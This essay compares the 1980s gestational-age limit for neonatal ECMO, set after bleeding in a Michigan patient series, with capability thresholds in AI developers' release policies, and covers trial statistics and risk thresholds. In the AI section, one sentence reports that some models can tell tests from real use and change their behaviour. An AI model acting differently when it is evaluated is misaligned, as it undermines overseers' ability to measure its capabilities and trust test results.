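# The gestational-age limit for neonatal ECMO as a precedent for withholding high-risk AI capabilities

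## Premature infants, life support and the release of AI models

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support in which a machine pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns it. The surgeon Robert Bartlett first used it to save a newborn in 1975. By October 2024, according to Neonatology on the Web's *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO)*, more than 36,500 newborns had received ECMO for respiratory failure, and 72% had survived to leave hospital. Most centres do not normally offer it to infants born before a gestational age of 34 weeks, counted from the mother's last menstrual period (full term is about 40 weeks). Doctors set this limit in the 1980s, based largely on a 1986 series of patients from Michigan, because the most premature infants so often bled into the brain while on ECMO.

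Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar decision. The skills that make a model useful to a chemist or a security engineer can also help someone plan an attack. A developer can release the model to everyone, limit who may use it, or withhold it. Developers and a government have recently held back powerful models. Could anyone set a limit for AI systems the way doctors set one for ECMO? No published work seems to make the comparison in detail, so the argument has to draw on medical and AI research separately.

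### Why premature lungs fail

A lung exchanges gas across the walls of tiny air sacs. The sacs stay open between breaths only because a film called surfactant lowers the surface tension of the fluid lining them. Infants born early make too little surfactant, so the sacs collapse, each breath takes great effort and blood oxygen falls. Doctors call this respiratory distress syndrome. In the most premature infants, the sacs have barely begun to form.

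Merck Manuals' *Respiratory Support in Neonates and Infants* describes treatment in steps, starting with extra oxygen, then continuous positive airway pressure (a steady pressure that holds the airways open), then ventilator breaths through the nose, then a ventilator connected to a tube in the windpipe. For infants who still cannot get enough oxygen, the remaining options include ventilation with very fast and shallow breaths, inhaled nitric oxide and ECMO.

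An infant breathing unaided draws air in by lowering the pressure in the chest, whereas a ventilator pushes air in by raising it. *Updates in Neonatal Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Artificial Placenta* (Spencer and Mychaliska, 2022) reports that ventilation can reduce surfactant production in very premature infants, set off inflammation and raise resistance in the lungs' blood vessels. The higher pressure in the chest also raises the pressure in the head, which doctors associate with bleeding there.

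A century of autopsies at Boston Children's Hospital fits that account. *Germinal Matrix-Intraventricular Hemorrhage* (Egesa, Odoch and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4.7% of the premature infants examined before the 1960s had the brain bleed typical of prematurity. The share reached 50% between 1975 and 1980, after positive-pressure ventilators arrived, and fell to 12.5% by 2005 as ventilators improved and doctors began giving surfactant and steroids. But autopsies cover only infants who died, and ventilators may have changed which infants lived long enough to bleed, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise ventilators caused.

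Many infants who go on ECMO have a problem other than respiratory distress syndrome. According to Spencer and Mychaliska, about three quarters of respiratory cases come from three conditions: a hole in the diaphragm that has stunted the lungs, inhaled meconium (the newborn's first stool), and persistently high pressure in the lungs' arteries. ECMO keeps the infant alive while the lungs recover or surgeons operate, but it cures none of these conditions.

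Doctors decide whether an infant needs ECMO partly by the oxygenation index, which multiplies the average airway pressure by the fraction of oxygen in the gas and by 100, then divides by the oxygen pressure in the arterial blood. An infant on pure oxygen with an average airway pressure of 16 and an arterial oxygen pressure of 40 scores 16 × 1.0 × 100 ÷ 40 = 40. Spencer and Mychaliska put mortality at 80% for infants above that score, and advise considering ECMO from a score of 25. Withholding ECMO from an infant this ill is therefore seldom the safe choice. An age limit makes sense only if the expected harm from treatment outweighs a high chance of death without it.

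### Bleeding beside the ventricles

The brain's ventricles are connected chambers filled with fluid. For much of pregnancy, a cell-rich layer called the germinal matrix lines their walls and produces the neurons and supporting cells that migrate outwards to form the brain. This layer needs a lot of blood, but its capillaries have thin walls and lack much of the structural support that mature vessels have. According to *A Review of the Occurrence of Intraventricular Hemorrhage in Preterm Newborns*, they are also wider than vessels in the cortex at the same age, which may make them more likely to burst.

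The germinal matrix shrinks towards term, but accounts of the timing differ. Ní Leidhin, Paddock and colleagues (2025), in *Paediatric cranial ultrasound*, report that it is largest at about 25 weeks and has regressed by 36. *A review of the current treatment methods for posthaemorrhagic hydrocephalus of infants* reports that it has nearly finished shrinking by 32. On either account the change is gradual, with no abrupt anatomical change at 34 weeks, so an infant born at 33 weeks differs from one born at 35 only in degree.

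*Cerebral Autoregulation, Brain Injury, and the Transitioning Premature Infant* describes two main explanations of how the vessels rupture. In the first, a swing in arterial pressure overwhelms the capillaries, which can happen after an infection, a rapid infusion of fluid or a drug that makes the heart pump harder. In the second, pressure builds up because something obstructs the veins that drain the matrix, such as a collapsed lung, a ventilator out of step with the infant or a turn of the head. Both probably contribute, and repeated periods of low blood flow followed by its sudden return weaken the vessels further.

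Doctors call the result intraventricular haemorrhage (IVH), and most grade it on a four-point scale that Papile and colleagues originally devised for CT scans. The outcomes below are for premature infants and come from Egesa and colleagues.

| Grade | Where the blood is | Died during first hospital stay | Developed hydrocephalus (fluid build-up in the ventricles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Germinal matrix only | 4% | 1% |
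| II | In the ventricles, which keep their normal size | 10% | 4% |
| III | In the ventricles, which it has stretched | 18% | 25% |
| IV | In the brain tissue beside the ventricles as well | 40% | 28% |

Papile's group thought grade IV was a bleed that had spread from the ventricle into the brain. Ní Leidhin and colleagues explain that doctors now see it as an infarction, in which the clot blocks the veins and the brain tissue they drain dies and bleeds. Survivors of grades III and IV have the highest risk of cerebral palsy and severe cognitive impairment. Nearly all IVH occurs in the first week of life, which is often also when an infant's lungs fail badly enough for doctors to consider ECMO.

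Intracranial haemorrhage (ICH) is any bleeding inside the skull. It includes IVH and bleeding in the cortex and in the cerebellum, which has its own germinal matrix. *Veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for respiratory and cardiac support in neonates* lists all of these among the typical findings on brain scans after ECMO. Infants born at term bleed too, and their IVH usually starts in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the ventricles' fluid.

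Most ECMO studies report ICH, but their rates vary widely. *Predictors of intracranial hemorrhage in neonatal patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* cites earlier work that found ICH in 9.9% to 28% of newborns on ECMO, and up to 57% of those affected died. The overall ICH rate includes bleeds that do not depend on the germinal matrix as well as those that do, so a fall in that rate need not mean that germinal matrix bleeds have become less likely.

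### The ECMO circuit

In venoarterial (VA) ECMO, the most common form in newborns, a surgeon opens the right side of the neck and places one tube, or cannula, in the internal jugular vein and another in the common carotid artery. The venous cannula reaches the right side of the heart, which receives oxygen-poor blood from the body. *Factors influencing the outcome of paediatric cardiac surgical patients* describes a circuit in which gravity drains this blood into a small flexible bladder and a roller pump pushes it into the membrane oxygenator.

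The membrane makes days of support possible. Blood flows along one side and oxygen along the other, so the blood takes up oxygen and releases carbon dioxide without touching the gas directly. Earlier heart-lung machines bubbled oxygen through the blood, which destroyed blood cells within hours, so the machines could be used only for the length of an operation. After the membrane, a heat exchanger warms the blood, and the arterial cannula returns it through the carotid artery to the aorta and the rest of the body.

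*Application of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in respiratory and circulatory support* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 premature infants treated with ECMO in China through cannulas of 8 to 10 French, or about 3 millimetres across. The pump moved 80 to 120 millilitres per kilogram each minute, roughly the infant's blood volume. Because the machine supplied oxygen, the doctors could turn the ventilator down to 10 to 20 gentle breaths a minute and let the lungs rest.

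Blood clots when it touches plastic, so the infant receives a continuous infusion of heparin, a drug that slows clotting. The Chinese centres aimed for a bedside clotting time of 180 to 220 seconds, about one and a half times normal. Heparin acts on blood throughout the infant's body, including the brain.

Venovenous (VV) ECMO returns the oxygenated blood to the right side of the heart, usually through a second channel in the same jugular cannula. It spares the carotid artery but relies on the infant's own heart to pump the blood. Spencer and Mychaliska report that most centres returned to VA support in 2019 because of safety concerns about one small cannula and because another went out of production. All 22 infants in the Chinese study had VA ECMO.

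### How the circuit could make an immature brain bleed

Heparin is the most obvious hazard. Even if it doesn't cause a bleed in the germinal matrix, it can allow a small one that might have sealed itself to keep growing. Premature infants also have immature clotting systems. Spencer and Mychaliska call the risk of thinning the whole body's blood prohibitive for infants born before 28 weeks. Their laboratory has worked on a circuit coating that releases nitric oxide, which would prevent clots on the plastic without heparin.

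The effect of using the neck vessels is more disputed. Surgeons generally tie off the right carotid artery beyond the cannula, which cuts the direct supply to the right half of the brain. Blood must then cross from the left through a ring of arteries at the brain's base, and it does so quickly. *ECMO in neonates* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which peak flow speed in the middle cerebral artery dropped and then recovered to 70% of its starting value within three to five minutes, while oxygen levels in the right frontal region fell by 12 to 25% for a few minutes before returning to normal. Some studies found injury concentrated on the right side, and others found no difference between the sides. Where the sides do differ, haemorrhage tends to occur on the left, which carries the extra flow, and damage from lack of blood on the right.

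Tying the jugular vein could matter more for the germinal matrix, because blocked drainage is one of the two suspected causes of rupture. The evidence on this is also divided. In some infants, blood flows more slowly through the large vein at the top of the brain after surgeons tie the jugular. But in about half of the infants tested, closing a drain placed in the upper end of the jugular did not change that flow, and healthy newborns can reroute the blood through other veins.

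A healthy brain also protects itself through autoregulation, in which its small arteries narrow when blood pressure rises and widen when it falls, keeping blood flow steady. Experiments on newborn lambs suggest that ECMO weakens this protection. Chalifoux, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral Autoregulation*, summarise a 1993 study that compared seven lambs on VA ECMO with seven whose right carotid and jugular the researchers had tied off without connecting a machine. Blood flow to the brain dropped in the ECMO lambs when the pressure driving it fell to between 39 and 25 millimetres of mercury, while flow in the other lambs stayed steady until the pressure went below 25. Since both groups had lost the same neck vessels, this suggests that the ECMO circuit itself caused the difference. However, the study tested low pressure, not the surges that burst matrix vessels.

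Evidence from infants is weaker but points in the same direction. In *The association between changes in cerebral hemodynamics and cerebrovascular complications*, newborns whose brain blood flow varied more while on ECMO had more bleeds and strokes. This may be because the sickest infants have both the least stable circulation and the worst outcomes. Rapid removal of carbon dioxide is another possible cause. According to *Organ crosstalk*, when a VV circuit clears it too fast, the brain's arteries narrow and the resulting lack of oxygen can lead to infarction or haemorrhage. Teams try to avoid sudden changes. Amodeo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2021), in *Neonatal respiratory and cardiac ECMO in Europe*, advise starting the pump at 20 millilitres per kilogram a minute and raising the flow over five to ten minutes.

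Some of the risk of bleeding exists before ECMO begins. Sepsis and severe lung disease impair autoregulation, and lack of oxygen causes the germinal matrix to grow new capillaries that are even more fragile than the existing ones. The infants who qualify for ECMO are therefore among those most likely to bleed even without it, so a raw count of haemorrhages during ECMO overstates how many it caused.

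No one has cleanly separated these causes in premature infants, but an age limit only requires that age track their combined effect well enough. A limit based on older equipment can become outdated, because a smaller dose of heparin or a steadier pump could change the combined effect at every age, and the limit would stay the same until someone revised it.

Birth before 34 weeks is a relative contraindication, a reason against treatment that doctors may override in a particular case. An earlier guideline from the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization, the international body that keeps the registry of ECMO patients, attributes this to more frequent intracranial haemorrhage and also lists a weight under 2 kilograms as a relative contraindication. Amodeo and colleagues reproduce criteria in which an existing intraventricular haemorrhage of grade III or above is an absolute contraindication.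 They add that centres vary widely in the lowest gestational age they will accept.

### How an AI developer decides on release

Before releasing a new model, and often during its training, a developer tests whether it can, for example, break into computer systems or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has published such thresholds since 2023, and OpenAI's cover cybersecurity among other fields. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. It finds that, besides thresholds, they include measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), measures against misuse by people who have access, and conditions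 for halting deployment.

A developer can release a model that stays below the capability threshold with ordinary protections. Above the threshold, the release decision depends on whether safeguards such as request filters and usage monitoring are strong enough. A developer that doubts them can keep the model in-house or restrict access to it. In a staged deployment, the developer starts with a small group of users and expands access as evidence comes in. Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that stay blocked for the public.

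A risk threshold, by contrast, sets how much expected harm is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity, whatever the technology can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly chance of more than one in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable, and a chance of less than one in a million as broadly acceptable. An equivalent for AI might cap how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

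A model's ability is only a proxy for that kind of risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get hold of it and how well society has prepared. But ability is much easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could cause harm and at what level of ability the risk would exceed that limit, and use that level as the working threshold. They would not base release decisions on risk estimates alone, because these are still too unreliable. Fixing a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is tolerable, but it also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate.

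AI companies have mostly not defined the risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on this measure. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests.

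The 34-week limit for ECMO resembles a capability threshold, because gestational age is a trait that doctors can establish before treatment and that tracks the risk of bleeding. Doctors could check how well it did so because they usually knew within days whether an infant they treated had bled. AI developers have no comparable set of cases for the disasters that worry them most. Their measurements are also less reliable, because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A similar limit for AI would need some other evidence that a given level of capability marks the point where release does more harm than good. Someone with the standing to do so would also have to decide how much harm is too much, and Koessler and colleagues think that should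 ultimately be regulators.

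## The Michigan series that set the limit

Neonatal ECMO began without an age limit. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO) Cardiopulmonary Support in Infancy*, by Bartlett, Gazzaniga and colleagues, described the nine newborns the team had treated at the University of California, Irvine, by March 1976. All nine had seemed certain to die on a ventilator, and three survived. The team turned away infants with other major congenital anomalies, brain damage or abnormal bleeding, but set no minimum age or weight.

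The first survivor, in 1975, was a full-term girl who had been blue from birth despite a ventilator and pure oxygen. Doctors connected her to ECMO when she was 18 hours old. They suspected that she had inhaled meconium, but tests showed that very high pressure in the arteries of her lungs was keeping blood out of them. She came off ECMO at seven days old. For some months she had a spastic right arm and trouble swallowing, both of which gradually resolved. Her nurses named her Esperanza, Spanish for "hope", and according to the University of Michigan she attended an anniversary event there in October 2024. Neonatology on the Web instead gives her diagnosis as meconium aspiration and her time on ECMO as 72 hours, which better fits a boy in the same series.

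Another of the three survivors was a premature boy who weighed 1.8 kilograms. He had respiratory distress syndrome, spent three days on ECMO and went on to develop normally.

Autopsies on the six newborns who died found bleeding inside the skull in five and severe brain swelling in the other. Four of the five who bled weighed more than 3 kilograms. The smallest infant in the series, at 1.1 kilograms, had the swelling but no bleeding. These nine cases gave little reason to single out prematurity as the main danger. Bartlett's team instead suspected that the bleeding came from long periods of acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood, common when tissues lack oxygen), and concluded that doctors should start ECMO sooner. They also knew that ECMO was not the only possible cause, since 80% of autopsies at their hospital on newborns who had died of respiratory failure showed bleeding inside the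 skull.

The bleeding continued as the series grew. Bartlett, Gazzaniga and colleagues (1977) reported it in 43% of 16 newborns; six of the 16 survived. By mid-1980 the team had treated 40 newborns, of whom 22 had survived, according to the *Report of the Workshop on Diffusion of ECMO Technology* (1993), the record of a 1990 meeting called by the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). In 1980 the project moved to the University of Michigan, where its caseload rose from a few a year to a few a month.

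The first dividing line was weight. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) reviewed 55 early patients from three centres. Twenty-eight of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kilograms at birth survived, compared with three of the 15 who weighed less. In its next study, the team put infants under 2 kilograms in a separate group, which was still open when the paper appeared. Doctors expected nearly all of these lighter infants to die without ECMO, so the low survival rate was not a clear reason to stop. Ann Greer of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, writing in the NICHD report, called ECMO a "desperation technology", one that doctors weigh against death, so that other risks can look minor.

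### Scanning the brain during ECMO

In the early 1980s, doctors could check for bleeding at the bedside with ultrasound through the soft spot in an infant's skull. *Cranial Sonography of the Infant Treated with Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* (Bowerman, Zwischenberger and colleagues, 1985) describes scans of 28 newborns before, during and after ECMO at Michigan between March 1981 and March 1984. The infants were born at 27 to 42 weeks' gestation and weighed 1.0 to 4.2 kilograms at birth.

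The hospital's two contraindications at the time were bleeding in the brain's ventricles or tissue, and an irreversible condition that ruled out an acceptable quality of life. Gestational age was not one of them. The team was more cautious with infants under 2 kilograms, who needed a scan within two hours of cannulation, rather than the 12 allowed for larger infants, and then every day.

Eight of the 28 bled after going on ECMO.

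| Gestational age | Birth weight | Haemorrhage | Outcome when the paper was written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 weeks | 1.0 kg | Grade III | Died |
| 30 weeks | 1.2 kg | Grade III | Died |
| 30 weeks | 2.1 kg (about 1.6 kg without excess fluid) | Grade III | Died |
| 32 weeks | 1.4 kg | Grade IV | Died |
| 32 weeks | 1.6 kg | Between the brain and its covering membranes | Died |
| 33 weeks | Over 2 kg | Grade I | Alive, developing normally |
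| 36 weeks | Over 2 kg | Grade I | Alive, developing normally |
| Post-term | Not given | Deep in the brain, around the thalamus | Alive, with marked developmental delay |

One of the grade III cases comes close to showing that the treatment caused the bleeding. A scan just before ECMO showed no bleeding. Half an hour after the pump started, blood had filled and stretched the ventricles. The doctors cut the heparin to the lowest dose that would still keep the circuit from clotting. By five hours much of the blood in the ventricles had clotted, but the ventricles kept swelling, and by 16 hours they were distorting the middle of the brain. Very sick premature infants often bleed in their first days, but it is hard to believe that this bleed started within half an hour of ECMO by coincidence. The case can't show which part of the treatment was responsible, because the neck surgery, the heparin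 and the change in blood flow all came at once.

### Eight of eight

In 1986 Robert Cilley and colleagues at Michigan published a retrospective review of 35 newborns treated with ECMO. Ten had bled inside the skull, and these ten were lighter and less mature than the rest.

| Gestational age | Bled | Did not bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 weeks | 8 | 0 |
| 35 weeks or more | 2 | 25 |

All eight premature infants died before their first birthday, six of them immediately after ECMO stopped. Of the two older infants who bled, one was normal at follow-up and the other died at 18 months.

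The child who died at 18 months was probably the post-term infant in Bowerman's series and also a patient in the trial that Bartlett and colleagues published in 1985. The trial patient weighed 3.2 kilograms, bled in the same region of the brain and died at the same age. The doctors used venovenous ECMO and left the carotid artery intact, so tying off the artery cannot explain this patient's bleed.

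The 33-week infant's outcome is less clear. Bowerman and colleagues reported in 1985 that the child had survived with normal development and a bleed they presumed insignificant. A year later, the review had no survivors below 35 weeks. The infant may have died after Bowerman's team finished writing, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with the grade I bleed, or one of the papers may be wrong. Either way, the review's "eight of eight" covers bleeds of any size. If the 33-week infant is among the eight, at most seven had a serious haemorrhage.

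Cilley's group concluded that the risk appeared low above 34 weeks and that ECMO "as it is presently performed" was contraindicated below 35. The restriction therefore applied to the way ECMO was then performed, and the group left open the possibility of revising it.

### What 35 infants can establish

Could the pattern be luck? Fisher's exact test answers this for small tables. Suppose that age had no bearing on who bled. There are about 23.5 million ways to choose which eight of the 35 infants are the premature ones, and in only 45 of them do all eight fall among the ten who bled. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k infants from n, the one-sided p-value is

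C(10, 8) ÷ C(35, 8) = 45 ÷ 23,535,820 ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million.

The actual rates are much less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight of eight runs from about 63% to 100%. If the true rate had been 63%, all eight infants would still have bled about one time in 40, so eight cases are too few to show that every infant below 35 weeks would bleed. For the older infants, two of 27, the interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The two intervals do not overlap, so infants below 35 weeks at Michigan in those years clearly bled more often than older ones.

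Results from more patients soon softened it. Bartlett (1987), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO) in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, reported on 120 newborns, with a rate of 89% below 35 weeks and 15% in full-term infants. The full-term rate is about twice the 7% in the 1986 review, though well within that figure's interval. Sinard and Bartlett (1990), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*, cite the 1986 review for a rate of 14% above 35 weeks, which does not match the review's count of two in 27.

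The Michigan doctors also chose their cutoff after seeing which patients had bled, so it separates those who bled from those who didn't better in this group than it will in future patients. A crude correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of cutoffs they could have chosen. With ages from 27 to 42 weeks, there are 15 possible cutoffs between whole weeks, which raises the p-value to about 0.00003. The link with prematurity is therefore still statistically significant by a wide margin. The correction doesn't show that 35 weeks was the right cutoff, and the germinal matrix shrinks too gradually to provide an anatomical one.

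The review also had no comparison group of equally sick premature infants who stayed on ventilators, so it cannot show how many of the eight bled because of ECMO. Whether ECMO left these eight worse off than they would have been without it is a separate question, since they were likely to die anyway. Age was also confounded with birth weight and with the type and severity of lung disease, and ten bleeds are far too few to separate their effects. Hardart and Fackler (1999) later tried to separate them in *Predictors of intracranial hemorrhage during neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, using data on 4,550 newborns from the international registry.

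Bowerman's paper adds detail to the review but little independent support. The two papers came from the same hospital and shared at least one author, and the bleeds match closely enough that most of the 28 infants are probably among the 35. If so, Bowerman's six premature infants who bled are six of the review's eight.

In the same year, *Hemorrhagic complications during extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (Sell, Cullen and colleagues, 1986) reported intracranial haemorrhage in 13 of 25 patients at a second hospital, or 52%, against 29% in the Michigan review. Six of the 13 died, and six survived with normal neurological function. Differences in patients, heparin or scanning could each account for the gap, and a bleeding rate from one hospital partly reflects that hospital's practices.

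The Michigan team was also changing its methods. In its trial between 1982 and 1984, it gave enough heparin to hold the bedside clotting time at around 250 seconds. By 1990, according to Sinard and Bartlett, the usual target had fallen to 180 to 200 seconds without new clotting problems. For patients who were already bleeding, the team had gone as low as 120 to 140 seconds. The phrase "as it is presently performed" was therefore out of date within about four years, at least for heparin.

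### From 35 weeks to 34

The limit was already in force when the review appeared. In a chapter of the NICHD report, Bartlett and Charles Stolar recall that ECMO below 35 weeks was "tabled in 1983" (put aside) because of the bleeding, and that prematurity became a contraindication in 1985. The pause may not have been complete. The Michigan group still described its study of infants weighing 1 to 2 kilograms as in progress in 1985, and most infants that small are premature.

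One hospital's rule spread partly because most ECMO centres opened after it was in place. New teams learned the method at an annual seminar that Bartlett's group ran, and took home a standard circuit and protocol. By the end of 1986, 18 centres had treated 715 newborns. Three years later there were 64 centres and more than 3,500 cases. The newer centres had little reason to find out for themselves what happened below the limit.

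By 1990 Bartlett and Stolar listed prematurity below 35 weeks as a relative contraindication. They thought that better control of heparin and blood flow had lowered the risk, and reported that the Michigan team had recently treated two premature infants without complications. If that continued, they wrote, prematurity would no longer be even a relative contraindication. This was plausible because the same thing had already happened with sepsis, a severe infection of the blood. In 1982 doctors thought that newborns with sepsis should not have ECMO, but by 1990 they routinely treated such infants with it. Still, two infants without complications is very weak evidence, because even if half of all premature infants bled on ECMO, two in a row would avoid bleeding a quarter of the time.

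The workshop's panel was more cautious than Bartlett and Stolar. It recommended considering ECMO for infants born at more than 35 weeks and called it inappropriate for those "under 2 kilograms and 36 weeks gestation" except in carefully controlled research. So as late as 1990, neither the inventors of the treatment nor the government's advisers used 34 weeks as the limit.

The figure in general use today is nevertheless 34 weeks. No single trial or committee decision seems to have changed it. Growing confidence in the technique probably helped, and the wording of the 1986 review may have too. The review called the risk low at "greater than 34 weeks" and ruled out ECMO at "less than 35 weeks". These limits are the same if age is counted in completed weeks, but if it is counted in days, an infant born at 34 weeks and three days is both low-risk and excluded. A doctor who remembered only the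 first phrase could easily have taken 34 weeks as the minimum.

Lowering the limit from 35 weeks to 34 admits every infant born between 34 weeks and 34 weeks and six days. The Michigan series justified an age limit, but it included too few of these infants to show which of the two limits is better. If six of its eight premature infants were the ones in Bowerman's paper, who were all born at 33 weeks or earlier, then at most two were born at 34 weeks. If there were two and both bled, the 95% confidence interval for the bleeding rate at 34 weeks would run from 16% to 100%, which overlaps the interval for the older infants. If there were none, both limits would have divided the 35 patients in the same way.

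### How much bleeding was too much

The Michigan doctors would use ECMO only if an infant had an estimated 80% or greater chance of dying without it, but nobody seems to have specified how much bleeding would rule it out. The 1986 review called the risk above 34 weeks "low" without defining what would count as high.

Bartlett wrote in 1987 that several centres were using ECMO as the treatment of choice for full-term infants who did not respond to conventional care, and he gave their bleeding rate as 15%. Doctors therefore accepted a bleeding rate of 15% and refused one of 89%. They might have accepted or refused a rate of 40%, but no one had to decide because the two groups' rates were so far apart.

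The gestational-age limit was the equivalent of a capability threshold, but the doctors had not based it on a risk threshold, meaning a maximum acceptable rate of bleeding. This worked while nearly every infant below the limit bled. Once later studies found lower rates in premature infants, doctors had to argue about whether those rates were low enough, and the Michigan papers contained no maximum to compare them with.

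## The randomised trials of ECMO above the limit

The Michigan doctors also required an estimated 80% chance of death without ECMO, and this condition shaped the randomised trials as much as the age limit did. Between 1982 and 1995, researchers in Michigan, Boston and Britain compared ECMO with ordinary intensive care. Each group used a measure of severity to pick infants who would probably die on a ventilator. If doctors overestimate the risk of death, they will credit ECMO with saving infants who would have lived anyway, and a control group is the best protection against that mistake.

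### Where the 80% came from

The estimate came from past patients. Bartlett and colleagues listed five ways for an infant to qualify. One was acute deterioration, which meant that for two hours, despite the best treatment the doctors could give, either arterial oxygen pressure stayed below 40 millimetres of mercury or blood pH stayed below 7.15. A single reading above the cutoff restarted the two-hour count. The team reported that more than 90% of the infants who met the criteria in its own unit before 1981 had died, but it did not publish the records.

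Doctors in Boston searched their files from 1982 and 1983 and found 39 infants with persistently high pressure in the lungs' arteries. Thirteen were severe cases, and 11 of those 13 (85%) had died. Ware (1989), the Boston trial's statistician, acknowledged in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that this figure was biased because the doctors had looked through the data for a subgroup with high mortality.

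Another of the Michigan criteria was the Newborn Pulmonary Insufficiency Index, a score based on how little oxygen and how much acid an infant's blood contained during the first 24 hours of life. It was useless in the trial because doctors had begun to hyperventilate infants, driving off carbon dioxide to make the blood alkaline and, they hoped, relax the lungs' arteries. This removed the acidity the index depended on, so a dying infant could get a reassuring score.

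Many centres later adopted the oxygenation index, taking a score of 40 to mean an 80% risk of death. In the NICHD report, Bartlett and Stolar caution that each hospital must work out the risk for itself. Ventilator pressure is part of the formula, so the score depends partly on how hard the doctors choose to ventilate. Of the 3,528 infants in the registry for 1980 to 1989, 18% qualified by the oxygenation index and 34% by a clinical judgement that "maximal therapy" had failed.

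### Why the figure goes out of date

An estimate from past patients holds only while ordinary care stays the same. Dworetz, Moya and colleagues (1989), in *Survival of Infants With Persistent Pulmonary Hypertension Without Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, reviewed one hospital's records for infants who had met the Michigan criteria but never had ECMO. One of six survived in 1980 and 1981, compared with nine of ten between 1986 and 1988.

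The hospital had stopped relying on hyperventilation in the meantime. The study was retrospective and very small, so it cannot show that this change saved the infants. But in the NICHD report, Stanley James and Jen-Tien Wung also suspected that aggressive ventilation was creating some of the need for ECMO. They cited several hospitals where 80 to 100% of such infants survived on ventilators alone, and called for new criteria.

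Ordinary care kept improving in the 1990s. According to Neonatology on the Web, fewer full-term infants became ill enough for ECMO because of surfactant, high-frequency ventilation and especially inhaled nitric oxide, which relaxes the lungs' arteries.

The success of ECMO also made the estimate harder to check. Once a hospital puts every infant who meets the criteria on ECMO, nobody sees how many would have survived without it. Bartlett and Stolar conceded in 1990 that this had made it impossible to determine the mortality of conventional treatment.

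### Michigan: drawing balls from an urn

Bartlett's team felt obliged to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a treatment it believed in from every second infant. It chose a method called randomised play-the-winner, which had existed on paper since 1969 without anyone using it in a clinical study. The method works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball.
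2. When an infant qualifies, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, they add an ECMO ball. If an infant dies on ECMO or survives on conventional care, they add a conventional ball.
4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop randomising, and all later infants get that treatment.

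Fourteen infants met the criteria between October 1982 and April 1984. The doctors excluded two, who both died, and assigned treatment by random draw to the first ten of the other 12.

| Infant | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3rd | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
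| 4th | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 5th to 9th | 5, rising to 9 | 1 | 83%, rising to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
| 10th | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

The last two infants got ECMO without a draw because ten ECMO balls had been added by then, one for each ECMO survivor or control death. Both survived. In total, all 11 infants on ECMO survived to leave hospital, and the one infant on conventional care died. Three of the 11 died later, two from conditions they were born with and one after a brain haemorrhage.

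Such a lopsided result was not a freak. Suppose that ECMO always works and conventional care always fails. Every infant then adds an ECMO ball, and the chance that all of the first ten get ECMO is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

or about 9%. The chance of exactly one control is about 27%. So even with the largest possible difference between the treatments, the design had more than a one-in-three chance of producing one control or none. The team wrote afterwards that it should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

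### What one control patient can show

Taken alone, the 12-infant trial shows very little about whether ECMO was the better treatment. If the treatments were equally good, one infant was going to die whatever the doctors did, and the single control was picked by lot, the infant who died would have been the control one time in 12, or 8%. Ware cites an exact calculation, based on the trial's urn rules, that gives a p-value of 0.051. According to the critics, the control was also the sickest infant in the trial. He was the oldest at entry, at nearly six days.

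Ware and the paediatrician Michael Epstein raised a more basic objection. The Michigan team had designed the trial to have at least a 95% chance of selecting the better treatment if survival differed by 40 percentage points. But if the two treatments were equally good, such a trial would still have selected ECMO half the time. Donald Berry, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, replied that this error rate averages over results that could have occurred but didn't. He thought the question was how strongly the actual result, together with data from earlier patients, favoured ECMO.

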